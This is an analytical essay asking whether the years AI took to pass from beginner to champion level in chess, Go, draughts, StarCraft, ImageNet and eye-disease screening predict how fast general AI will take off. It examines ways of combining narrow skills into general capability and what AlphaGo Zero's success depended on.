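# Do the speeds at which AI overtook humans in single domains predict the pace of general AI?

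## The question and the measured crossings

Artificial intelligence (AI) caught up with the best human player at draughts in the 1990s, at chess in the 2000s and at Go in the 2010s. At about the same time as Go, it matched trained people at labelling photographs and at spotting one kind of eye disease. Researchers have tried to date AI's progress from beginner to expert in these tasks, and they estimate that it took about half a century in chess but three years in labelling photographs. Forecasters treat these durations as evidence of how fast AI will advance once it has something like the full range of human abilities. Some conclude that it will advance slowly and others that it will advance quickly, often using the same games as evidence.

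### Terms

A *narrow domain* is one bounded task or field with its own measure of skill, such as chess or image labelling. The futurist Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI in 2005 as systems for "particular functions that used to require the application of human intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* stresses the word "particular", because a narrow system may do its one job better than any person alive. The *human range* in a domain runs from the skill of a beginner to that of the best living human. A *crossing* is AI's passage through that range, and its speed is measured by how many calendar years it takes.

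*General capability* is competence at about as many kinds of task as people can do. It has no agreed scale, and the usual shorthand, "human-level", is misleading. As Katja Grace (2015) explains in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, if skills develop at different rates, a machine that finally has all the skills people have will already be far better than people at some of them, as computers are at arithmetic.

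*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general capability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one years or decades, though usage varies widely. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, counts a rise over "months or years" as slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* instead calls a takeoff slow if each generation of AI speeds up AI research somewhat more than the last, and fast if a single insight raises machines' capability all at once. In an expert survey from the early 2010s, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly outdo every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty.

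A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its base rate. An insurer pricing cover for a nineteen-year-old driver looks up how often other nineteen-year-olds crash. Someone who predicts the pace of general AI from how quickly AI overtook humans at chess and Go is using those crossings as a reference class, and has to assume that general AI is a similar case.

Chess is the best-measured crossing because chess players have *Elo ratings*. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives an expected score:

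E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the first player's rating minus the second's, and E is the share of the points the first player is expected to score, with a draw worth half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, a beginner is rated around 1000, a strong club player 1800, and world champion Garry Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2882 in 2014. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the chess program Stockfish was rated 3652 on one engine list in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts a top engine's expected win rate against Carlsen at his peak at 98.8%. Such comparisons are a little imprecise, since a rating only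 has meaning relative to a pool of opponents and engines mostly play each other.

### Six crossing times

Most of the figures in circulation come from AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress, and from a few companion pages it published around then.

| Domain | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program at about 800 Elo | 2006: a program's rating passes the human record | about 49 |
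| Go | before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956, at latest 1961: beginner level | 1994: Chinook level with the world champion | about 38, at least 33 |
| StarCraft (video game) | 1998: programs that beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | 2012: level of an untrained person | 2015: level of a trained person | 3 |
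| Diabetic retinopathy (eye disease) | 1996: just below expert level | late 2016: expert level | 20 by its dates; "around ten" in the page's own summary |

For most crossings, the researchers counted from the earliest sign of beginner-level performance they could find, which was sometimes only an informed guess. They stopped at a famous match, a rating, or the score of whichever skilled humans happened to have been tested. The range of skill between start and end differs so much from row to row that the years in the last column do not measure the same gain in skill.

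Chess is the best-supported estimate in the table, but the length of the crossing still depends on the start and end points chosen. The starting rating of 800 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could find no source. Another unsourced graph has some machine above 1000 by around 1950. The crossing ends in 2005, when the program Rybka reached 2902, against Kasparov's best of 2851. Deep Blue's 1997 victory does not count as the end because winning one match doesn't show a higher rating overall, but using that date would give a crossing of 40 years. The first entry in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* is a 1984 program rated 1631 Elo, somewhat better than an average player. Measured from that program, the rest of the human range took only 21 years.

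For the other board games, the early evidence is thin. Go programs of the 1980s seldom entered human tournaments, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on one Go programmer's recollection and a Go wiki for its estimate. In draughts, nobody seems to know how well Arthur Samuel's program played when he showed it on television in 1956. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) rates it "at least beginner" partly because of a story that the demonstration raised IBM's share price. The draughts end point is also odd, because Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Still, shifting the dates by five or even ten years leaves the crossing times for all three board games above twenty years.

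The StarCraft measurement is less reliable. Korzekwa (2020) based the start of the crossing on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and the end on AlphaStar's win over MaNa, a professional who had placed about thirteenth in that year's championship circuit. His table labels this level "superhuman", but his text says only that AlphaStar was at a broadly high professional level, and even that depends on whether the machine may issue commands faster than a human hand can. The measured crossing therefore ends somewhere below the top of the human range.

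ImageNet's three years are the shortest time in the table, but the figure is weak evidence. In the ImageNet test, a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the beginner's level on five volunteers, whose median error was 19%. The top of the range is 5.1%, the error of the better of two trained annotators. Hardly anyone practises labelling ImageNet pictures, so the top of the range has no equivalent of a chess champion like Carlsen. Image classifiers had also been worse than an untrained person for at least fourteen years before the three-year crossing began. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* uses other cut-offs and gives a crossing time of four years, from 2013 to 2017. The test may also make machines look better than they are, since MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* reports that existing image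 test sets lean towards pictures that people recognise at a glance.

The twenty years in the eye-disease row cover only the last part of the crossing. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) compared programs with ophthalmologists on sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes caught) and specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared). The specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it already beat them on sensitivity. The end point also depends on the test. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86% and most of the algorithms did no better than human graders.

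Two other cases fit the same pattern. In limit hold'em poker, AI took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. In the quiz show Jeopardy, AI went from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players in two or three years, but AI Impacts guesses in *The range of human intelligence* that crossing the whole human range took a decade or more.

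### One record, two readings

The slow reading is based on the decades that game programs took to improve from beginner to champion. Because of that history, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, expected that general AI would also need some time to pass through the human range. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving cites her post as an example of the case for a slow takeoff. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a LessWrong discussion post, interprets draughts, chess and Go the same way. It leaves out the hours in which DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level, because the first programs at a low human level were decades older, but it concedes that those hours may matter more for forecasting.

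The fast reading starts where the slow one stops, at the point where AI matches the best humans. *The road from human-level to superintelligent AI may be short*, from AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, argues that the human range may be a small window in a much larger space of possible intelligence. It cites chess and Go, where AI went from matching the best players to far surpassing them in only years. Go is the stronger example. Five months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, its successor AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him, a lead of about 360 points on the Elo formula. Language models have since provided newer evidence for the fast reading. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically went from well below expert level to expert level in one to two years.

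In chess, the two readings are compatible. By AI Impacts' figures, the best machine rose from 800 Elo in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by July 2020, or about 47 points a year. The dates and rating pools are too rough for the closeness of those rates to mean much, but the figures show no sign of slow progress followed by a sudden jump. The human range is about 2,000 points wide, while a 400-point lead leaves a human opponent with almost no chance. At a steady pace, a machine would take nearly half a century to cross the human range and less than a decade to gain that lead.

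The blogger Scott Alexander has taken both sides. In an early FAQ on superintelligence, he used Go to support the case for fast crossings. In 1997 a program needed a large handicap to beat an eleven-year-old, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. Later, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he compared this example with Grace's graphs and found her evidence for slow crossings "overall very convincing". *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* moves the Go dates fifty years into the future to illustrate a takeoff that is neither fast nor slow.

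### The inference in premises

Written out, the argument that both camps use has three premises.

The first premise is that in narrow domains, AI took time T to cross the human range, or to go from the top of that range to far above it.

The second premise is that general capability relates to narrow skills in a specified way, so we can derive a time for general AI from the times for single domains.

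Premise 3: Future progress will resemble the past progress that produced T.

Conclusion: General AI will take a time derived from T to cross the human range, or to leave it behind.

The alternatives in Premise 1 should be kept separate. Takeoff begins at roughly human-level general capability, so most of the 49 years in chess correspond to a period before takeoff. A forecaster who uses those years to estimate the length of a takeoff is measuring the wrong period. Once the alternatives are separated, Premise 1 is a matter of record, accurate to within about a decade for the board games and much less accurate for the other domains.

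Premise 2 usually goes unstated. People who think general capability requires every skill will wait for the slowest crossing, while those who think one underlying ability drives all the skills will expect the crossings to happen at about the same time. The table doesn't show which view is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, calls the relationship between measurable scores and general intelligence unclear. AI Impacts also said that general intelligence might behave differently from chess because it depends less on training.

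A caveat from AI Impacts, which collected the figures, applies to premise 3. *The range of human intelligence* notes that past crossing rates tell us less if machines improve in a substantially different way than before, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

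## How many narrow skills add up to general capability

Forecasters who reason from chess and Go rarely explain how single skills relate to general capability. Katja Grace did so in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, written in January 2015, which asked how long AI would take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein. She noted that AI had crossed the human range slowly in chess and Go, and had taken about two decades to cross it in backgammon. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually, and the clearest cases of a quick crossing were easy or very narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She argued that if AI passes through the human range gradually in many skills, and at different times, combining those skills probably won't make general performance change much faster. She also saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress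 faster than a narrow one. She therefore expected some delay between AI that could do a minimum-wage job and AI that could do the work of an AI researcher.

Grace also cautioned that the board games pose similar problems, so they could all be exceptions. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more training data. Human-like thinking may also improve more with added hardware than chess programs do, which gain only 30 to 60 Elo points when their hardware doubles. Grace roughly estimated that people gain 300 points per doubling of brain size. One standard deviation in brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size correlates at about a third with intelligence, so seven standard deviations of brain size correspond to roughly two of intelligence.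 A book on chess talent equates that with 300 Elo points, though Grace calls the figure unjustified.

If chess programs had scaled that way, they would have needed about seven doublings to cover the 2,000 points of the human range. They actually gained 30 to 60 points per doubling, so they needed between 33 and 67 doublings. But the estimate of seven extrapolates a weak correlation, found among people whose brains differ in size by about a tenth, to a brain twice the size. Grace described the correlations as problematic but suggestive.

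A reader commenting on Grace's post suggests that the gap between chess beginners and masters may mostly reflect practice, since masters have trained far more. The reader compares this to giving a language model extra training on British history. The model would then score far higher on history questions, perhaps by a margin worth twenty years of AI progress, without becoming more capable in general. The human range could therefore be wide in chess but narrow in general ability, and AI might cross the narrow range quickly.

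### Adding the skills up

Grace's step from the parts to the whole is correct if general capability is a weighted sum of skills:

G(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is how far AI has got through the human range in domain i by time t, from 0 for a beginner to 1 for the best human. The weights w add up to 1. If AI never loses ground and progress beyond the best human doesn't count, each curve spreads its rise over time much as a probability distribution spreads its probability. So each rise has an average date, its midpoint mᵢ, and a variance σᵢ², which is large when the rise is drawn out. The total rise has the variance

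Var(G) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m̄)²

where m̄ is the weighted average of the midpoints. In words, the variance of the total equals the average variance of the single rises plus the variance of their midpoints. The variance of the midpoints can't be negative, so the total rise is always at least as drawn out as its parts are on average.

For example, if ten domains are equally weighted and AI crosses each at a steady pace in three years, how long the total rise takes depends on when each crossing starts.

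| Gap between starts | Length of total rise | Average variance of single rises | Variance of midpoints | Standard deviation of total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 0.75 | 74.25 | 8.7 years |
| 1 year | 12 years | 0.75 | 8.25 | 3.0 years |
| None | 3 years | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 years |

With three-year gaps between crossings, their midpoints account for 99% of the variance. If AI took one year instead of three to cross each domain, with the same starting dates, the total time would fall only from 30 years to 28. This is a problem for both camps, which usually quote how long a crossing took. If general capability is a sum of narrow skills, the time between crossings can matter much more.

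The formula can be roughly applied to the six measured crossings in games, image labelling and eye disease. If progress through each crossing had been steady, the midpoints would run from about 1975 for draughts to 2013 for ImageNet, and their spread would account for a little over 70% of the total variance. This figure only illustrates the formula, because nobody chose those six domains to represent human skills.

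### When the weakest skill counts most

A sum lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. If a job needs every skill, a better rule may be the minimum, which sets general capability equal to the weakest skill. In the example with three-year gaps, the minimum stays at zero for 27 years, while AI finishes nine of the ten domains, and then rises to one over the next three years. The last domain alone determines when general capability rises and how fast.

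AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considers a similar argument, which it calls "uneven skills". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level general capability. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace drivers everywhere, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when they arrive. AGI could bring similar jumps in many skills at once. AI Impacts finds the argument weak because uneven skills should cause a jump whenever one kind of process replaces another, and large jumps are rare in the history of technology. People can also use computers for part of a job before computers can do all of it. Drivers already use them to navigate, so navigation won't suddenly improve when computers take over the driving.

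When several parts are imperfect, the product of their success rates is lower than the minimum. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing it is the ten chances multiplied together. At 80% reliability per step, the task succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement in each step, from 80% to 95%, makes the task more than five times as likely to succeed.

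Steady improvement on each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement on the whole task. If the reliability of every step rises steadily from zero to 100% over three years, each step takes 29 months to go from 10% to 90%, but the whole task does so in about seven months, near the end of the period. Tests of complete tasks would show almost no success for two years and then a rapid rise, even though tests of the individual steps would show steady improvement throughout.

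The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. If the system can detect a failed step and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step's reliability rises from 80% to 96%, and all ten steps succeed 66% of the time. So the suddenness depends partly on whether mistakes are easy to detect and repair.

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, writes it as a generalised mean of n skill scores s:

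Gₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strong skill can compensate for a weak one. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum.

Fourati applied the formula to a scoring system from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, who divide human cognition into ten abilities and give each a tenth of the total. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its 2025 model GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The choice of mean changes the result a great deal:

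| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% |

Fourati's average for GPT-5 is a point above the one Hendrycks and colleagues give. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces zeros with a millionth, and replacing them with a trillionth would give about 4%. He prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. In support, he points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But his average and the puzzle scores have no common scale, so their closeness is poor evidence that his average measures generality.

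Fourati also considered a later model with GPT-5's scores except for memory storage, which would rise from zero to 30%. With the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the ordinary average rises from 57% to 60%. The geometric mean rises to 54% from zero, or from about 15% with Fourati's substitute for zero. The effect of partly fixing one skill therefore depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

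### The missing gear

Some people expect general AI to arrive this way, after a long period in which the parts improve without improving the whole. The wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* describes this as an argument for a discontinuity in which the last piece is small. In the "secret sauce" idea, by contrast, the last piece is a major conceptual breakthrough. The page quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that a few gears making up 2% of a machine's mass can account for far more than 2% of its performance. His example was feral children, who have human brains but lack what other people would have taught them.

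The clearest case is probably whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to model the debate about AI risk, supposes that an emulation 99% of the way to completion would have far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. A chess program is different, since one that evaluates positions slightly worse still plays only slightly worse chess. Whether general AI is more like the emulation or the chess program may depend on how people build it.

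A jump is also possible without a missing gear if few discoveries remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are about equally large, so the last of three would supply a third of the remaining improvement, and the last of a hundred would supply 1%. The post counts up to nine new breakthroughs as "few" and ten to a hundred as an intermediate number, but it acknowledges that it doesn't settle what a breakthrough is.

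AI Impacts has a good economic reply to the missing gear. It argues that if reaching some threshold would bring outsized gains, developers will put more effort into reaching it, until the cost offsets much of the gain. In its example, a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Gunmakers would pay almost a hundred times as much to get there, so the technical jump would bring no comparable jump in value for money. The product rule gives this reply some support, because adding one percentage point to a skill raises the product most when that skill is the weakest. Developers therefore have a reason to improve the weakest skill first, but they have to know which one it is. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether the reply assumes that people can locate the threshold in advance, and the reply does seem to assume this.

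The page also gives a less technical argument for the missing gear. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had much the same design as any professor's, so a few small changes may separate ordinary from extraordinary ability. This shows at most that small differences in brains can matter a lot. Yudkowsky himself noted that human intelligence couldn't have evolved around a literally missing gear, because evolution doesn't build a machine around a part that doesn't exist yet.

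### Who chooses the weights

Even people who accept adding up skill scores have to decide how much each skill counts. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and left out physical skills and specialised job knowledge. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights a system that cannot retain new information loses only ten points, the same as a system that scores zero on speed. He thinks memory is part of what makes something intelligent, in a way that speed is not.

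*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes its domains from the same theory of human abilities, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, which psychologists built from a century of mental tests. But it gives half the total score to the average of the cognitive domains and half to sensing and movement, so a program with perfect scores in every cognitive domain but no body would get 50%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) discusses the equal-weight score and concludes that the theory fixes the list of domains but leaves the test's designer to choose how to weight and combine them.

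Those choices affect speed as well as level. In the example with ten domains and three-year gaps, if the last domain had half the weight, half the total rise would come in the final three years and the other half would take the previous 27. If the first domain had that weight instead, general capability would seem to rise quickly and then slowly, even though AI would overtake humans in each domain at the same time as before.

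Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to derive the weights from a general principle. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence, and give simple environments more weight:

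Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(μ, π) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

A chess champion scores almost nothing on this measure. Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. If a program describing chess took only 100 bits, which is surely too few in any ordinary programming language, going from beginner to champion could not add even one part in 10³⁰ to the score. The same is true of most things people do for a living. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of 100 bits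 or fewer determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. So the measure gives a formal sense in which overtaking humans in a narrow domain isn't general progress, but it would be a poor gauge of takeoff even if anyone could calculate it. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K is uncomputable and can only be approximated.

The principle also leaves open the choice of reference machine, roughly the programming language, on which a program's length depends. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But each extra bit halves the weight, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some language gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.

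Leike and Hutter choose a language that puts nearly all the weight on one hostile environment. To make AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, look unintelligent, they use an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other move leads to full reward forever. They agree that such languages are unnatural but know of no successful way to define a natural one, so the weights still depend on which language someone chooses.

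### What decides between the rules

How much the choice of rule matters depends partly on how close together the midpoints of the crossings are. If they are three years apart, the sum reaches one half by year 15, while the minimum and the product stay at zero for another twelve years. If all ten crossings happen together, all three rules reach their maximum in year three and differ only in how suddenly they rise in the last months. Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, which favours the shorter times.

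The gaps may also shrink without any change in the order of the domains. If one skill needs more effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) than another, the number of years between them depends on how fast effective compute grows. Tom Davidson, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses this idea in his model of takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that going from AI that could do 20% of jobs to AI that could do all of them would take one to nine tenfold increases in effective compute, with about four most likely. Four tenfold increases would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, but only one year if it grew 10,000-fold a year. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* therefore holds that this transition could take less than a year even if progress is continuous.

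The other fact is how many skills each task requires. Most tasks require more than one skill but not all of them, so a realistic model lies between the sum and the minimum. Suppose AI gains ten skills one at a time, and each task requires m of them, with every combination equally common. The last skill then makes a fraction m/10 of all tasks possible. That is 10% if each task requires one skill, as in the sum, and half if each requires five. If each requires all ten, no task is possible until AI gains the last skill.

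Weak components often slow down real work, which suggests a high m. But people can lower m by supplying the skill the machine lacks, as drivers did when they let computers navigate. AI Impacts notes that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts much faster than a person but can't steer safely, a human driver can't make use of its speed.

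## What the narrow successes depended on

The speeds at which AI overtook humans in past domains are a good guide to future ones only if the new domains share the features that let AI succeed in the old ones. Go shows these features most clearly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its method has four steps, and each relies on a feature of Go that makes the game unusually easy for a machine to learn. Such features are a task's *domain-specific structure*.

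### AlphaGo Zero step by step

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to suggest moves and judge positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write the network as

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position, including the last few moves. The output p gives each possible move a probability, and v scores the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Before training, both outputs are worthless. Go suits this step because it has a discrete set of moves. A player can put a stone on one of 361 points or pass, so p is a list of 362 numbers. Go also gives both players full information, so the network's input contains everything that bears on the next move. A poker program has to allow for cards it can't see.

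Next, a tree search improves on the network's suggestions by looking ahead. For each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, which follow possible continuations from the current position. At every point, a simulation picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the positions that this move has led to, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. At first U dominates, so the search follows the moves that the network rates as most probable. As N grows, U shrinks, and the search concentrates on the moves that have scored best. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually a much better guide to strong moves than p. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. That gap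 of 2,130 points is about as wide as the human range in chess, though the two rating scales aren't strictly comparable.

AlphaGo Zero's search needs exact rules and a perfect, fast simulator. It has to compute the exact board after every move it considers, and it runs all 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. A simulator that got one move in a hundred wrong would have the right board after 50 moves only about 60% of the time.

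AlphaGo Zero then plays whole games against itself, choosing its moves with π. When a game ends, the rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. This let it learn from 4.9 million games in three days without anyone judging them. A full-time referee spending one minute on each game would have needed about forty years.

In the last step, training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

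l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's π. The third penalises large parameters, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games. The network learns to produce at once the move probabilities that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

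The regularity of the Go board also helps training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the rules of Go are the same at every point. That suits a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns everywhere. Rotating and reflecting a position gives eight equivalent positions to learn from.

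But Go already had all these features in the 1980s, and AI still took more than thirty years to cross the human range. The features make a fast crossing possible once someone has a method that can use them and enough computing power to run it. AlphaGo Zero's three days cover only the training of one program, and the team that built it had already spent years on Go. Some of the program's strength came from the team's design choices. In Silver and colleagues' tests, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI can improve very fast, grants in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Go is a closed system and allows self-play.

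### Deep Blue and the image classifiers

Deep Blue also had exact rules and a fast simulator, but people supplied its judgement of positions. Chess programs of its type score a position with a weighted sum:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature that experts thought important, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure or the safety of the king, and each w is a weight that programmers tuned by hand or by computer. The program then searches ahead, skipping any line of play that provably can't beat one it has already found. Its fast search makes up for its crude evaluation of positions. Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, examined 80,000.

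AI took half a century to cross the human range in chess partly because people took a long time to write chess knowledge into programs and build computers fast enough to use it. A forecaster can't assume that a system that learns to evaluate positions for itself will be as slow. The chess record also doesn't show how long the same approach would take in a field where experts can't write down what they know.

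Image classification programs learned from photographs that people had labelled, because the task had no simulator and no rules defining what a photograph of a dog looks like. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the winner of the ImageNet competition had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AlexNet, a deep neural network, cut it to 16.4% in 2012, and in February 2015 a Microsoft system reached 4.94%, just below a trained human annotator's 5.1%. AlexNet's developers concluded that deeper networks would do better but needed more computation, which better graphics chips were making available. The three years between AlexNet and Microsoft's result do not include the time other people had already spent collecting and labelling the pictures.

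The labels also shaped what the test measured. Contestants had to choose among 1,000 categories, and some human errors came from not knowing that the right category existed. The programs had trained on all 1,000, so some of their advantage was familiarity with the list. Silver and Hassabis (2017), both of DeepMind, acknowledge more generally that AI's successes in fields such as image classification and speech recognition often came from specialist systems that drew on enormous amounts of human expertise and data.

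### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, which they could have used to acquire many other skills. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning and gave it the result.

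Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives the ratio in words: the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them. Leaving out some weights, Chollet's version in symbols is

I = average over tasks of (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the system reaches. G is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. P is the system's priors, the knowledge and structure it had at the start, and E is its experience. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed fewer priors and less experience is more intelligent.

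Ranking learners by how quickly they improve over time can give the opposite result to ranking them by how much they improve per game. Someone who plays five games of Go a day for twenty years plays 36,500 games. AlphaGo Zero played 134 times as many in three days. It learned far faster per day than any person, but may have learned more slowly per game. The comparison is rough because AlphaGo Zero also ended up far stronger, while people study other players' games and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, it shows that AI can overtake humans quickly in a domain because experience there is easy to supply.

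*AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a small 2011 experiment in which people and a program learned to sort images into two categories from the same number of examples. People got 13.7% wrong on average, and the program got 50% wrong, the same as guessing. The program used hand-designed features that later networks have made obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current AI. But the experiment compared how well people and a program learn from equal experience, which the ImageNet scores did not measure.

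One objection is that employers and forecasters care what a system can do, however inefficiently it learned. Chollet partly agrees, since he considers skill the right measure when people only want the originally specified task done. His distinction between skill and learning efficiency matters when someone uses one domain to predict another, because experience may be harder to get in the second. A thousand laboratories each running one experiment a week would need 94 years to run 4.9 million experiments. A system that learned as inefficiently as AlphaGo Zero would be useless there, unless it could learn from a simulation or bring knowledge from elsewhere.

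### How much was built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputes this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a is a system's innate algorithms, r its innate ways of representing things, k its innate knowledge and e its experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be very small. In AlphaGo Zero, none of them is. The programmers built in the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and a way of using its symmetries. They also chose a convolutional network, which already treats a pattern in one corner like the same pattern in another.

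Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no rules or tree search. He infers that AlphaGo Zero owes part of its strength to this extra structure. The inference assumes that the Atari system could not have learned Go to a high level, which is plausible. Marcus also guesses that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and didn't report the failure.

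The best reply is that little of the built-in structure is specific to Go. AlphaZero stopped using symmetry and applied the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Chess fits the network less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play all three games. Tree search is useful in any game where a program can work out the consequences of a move.

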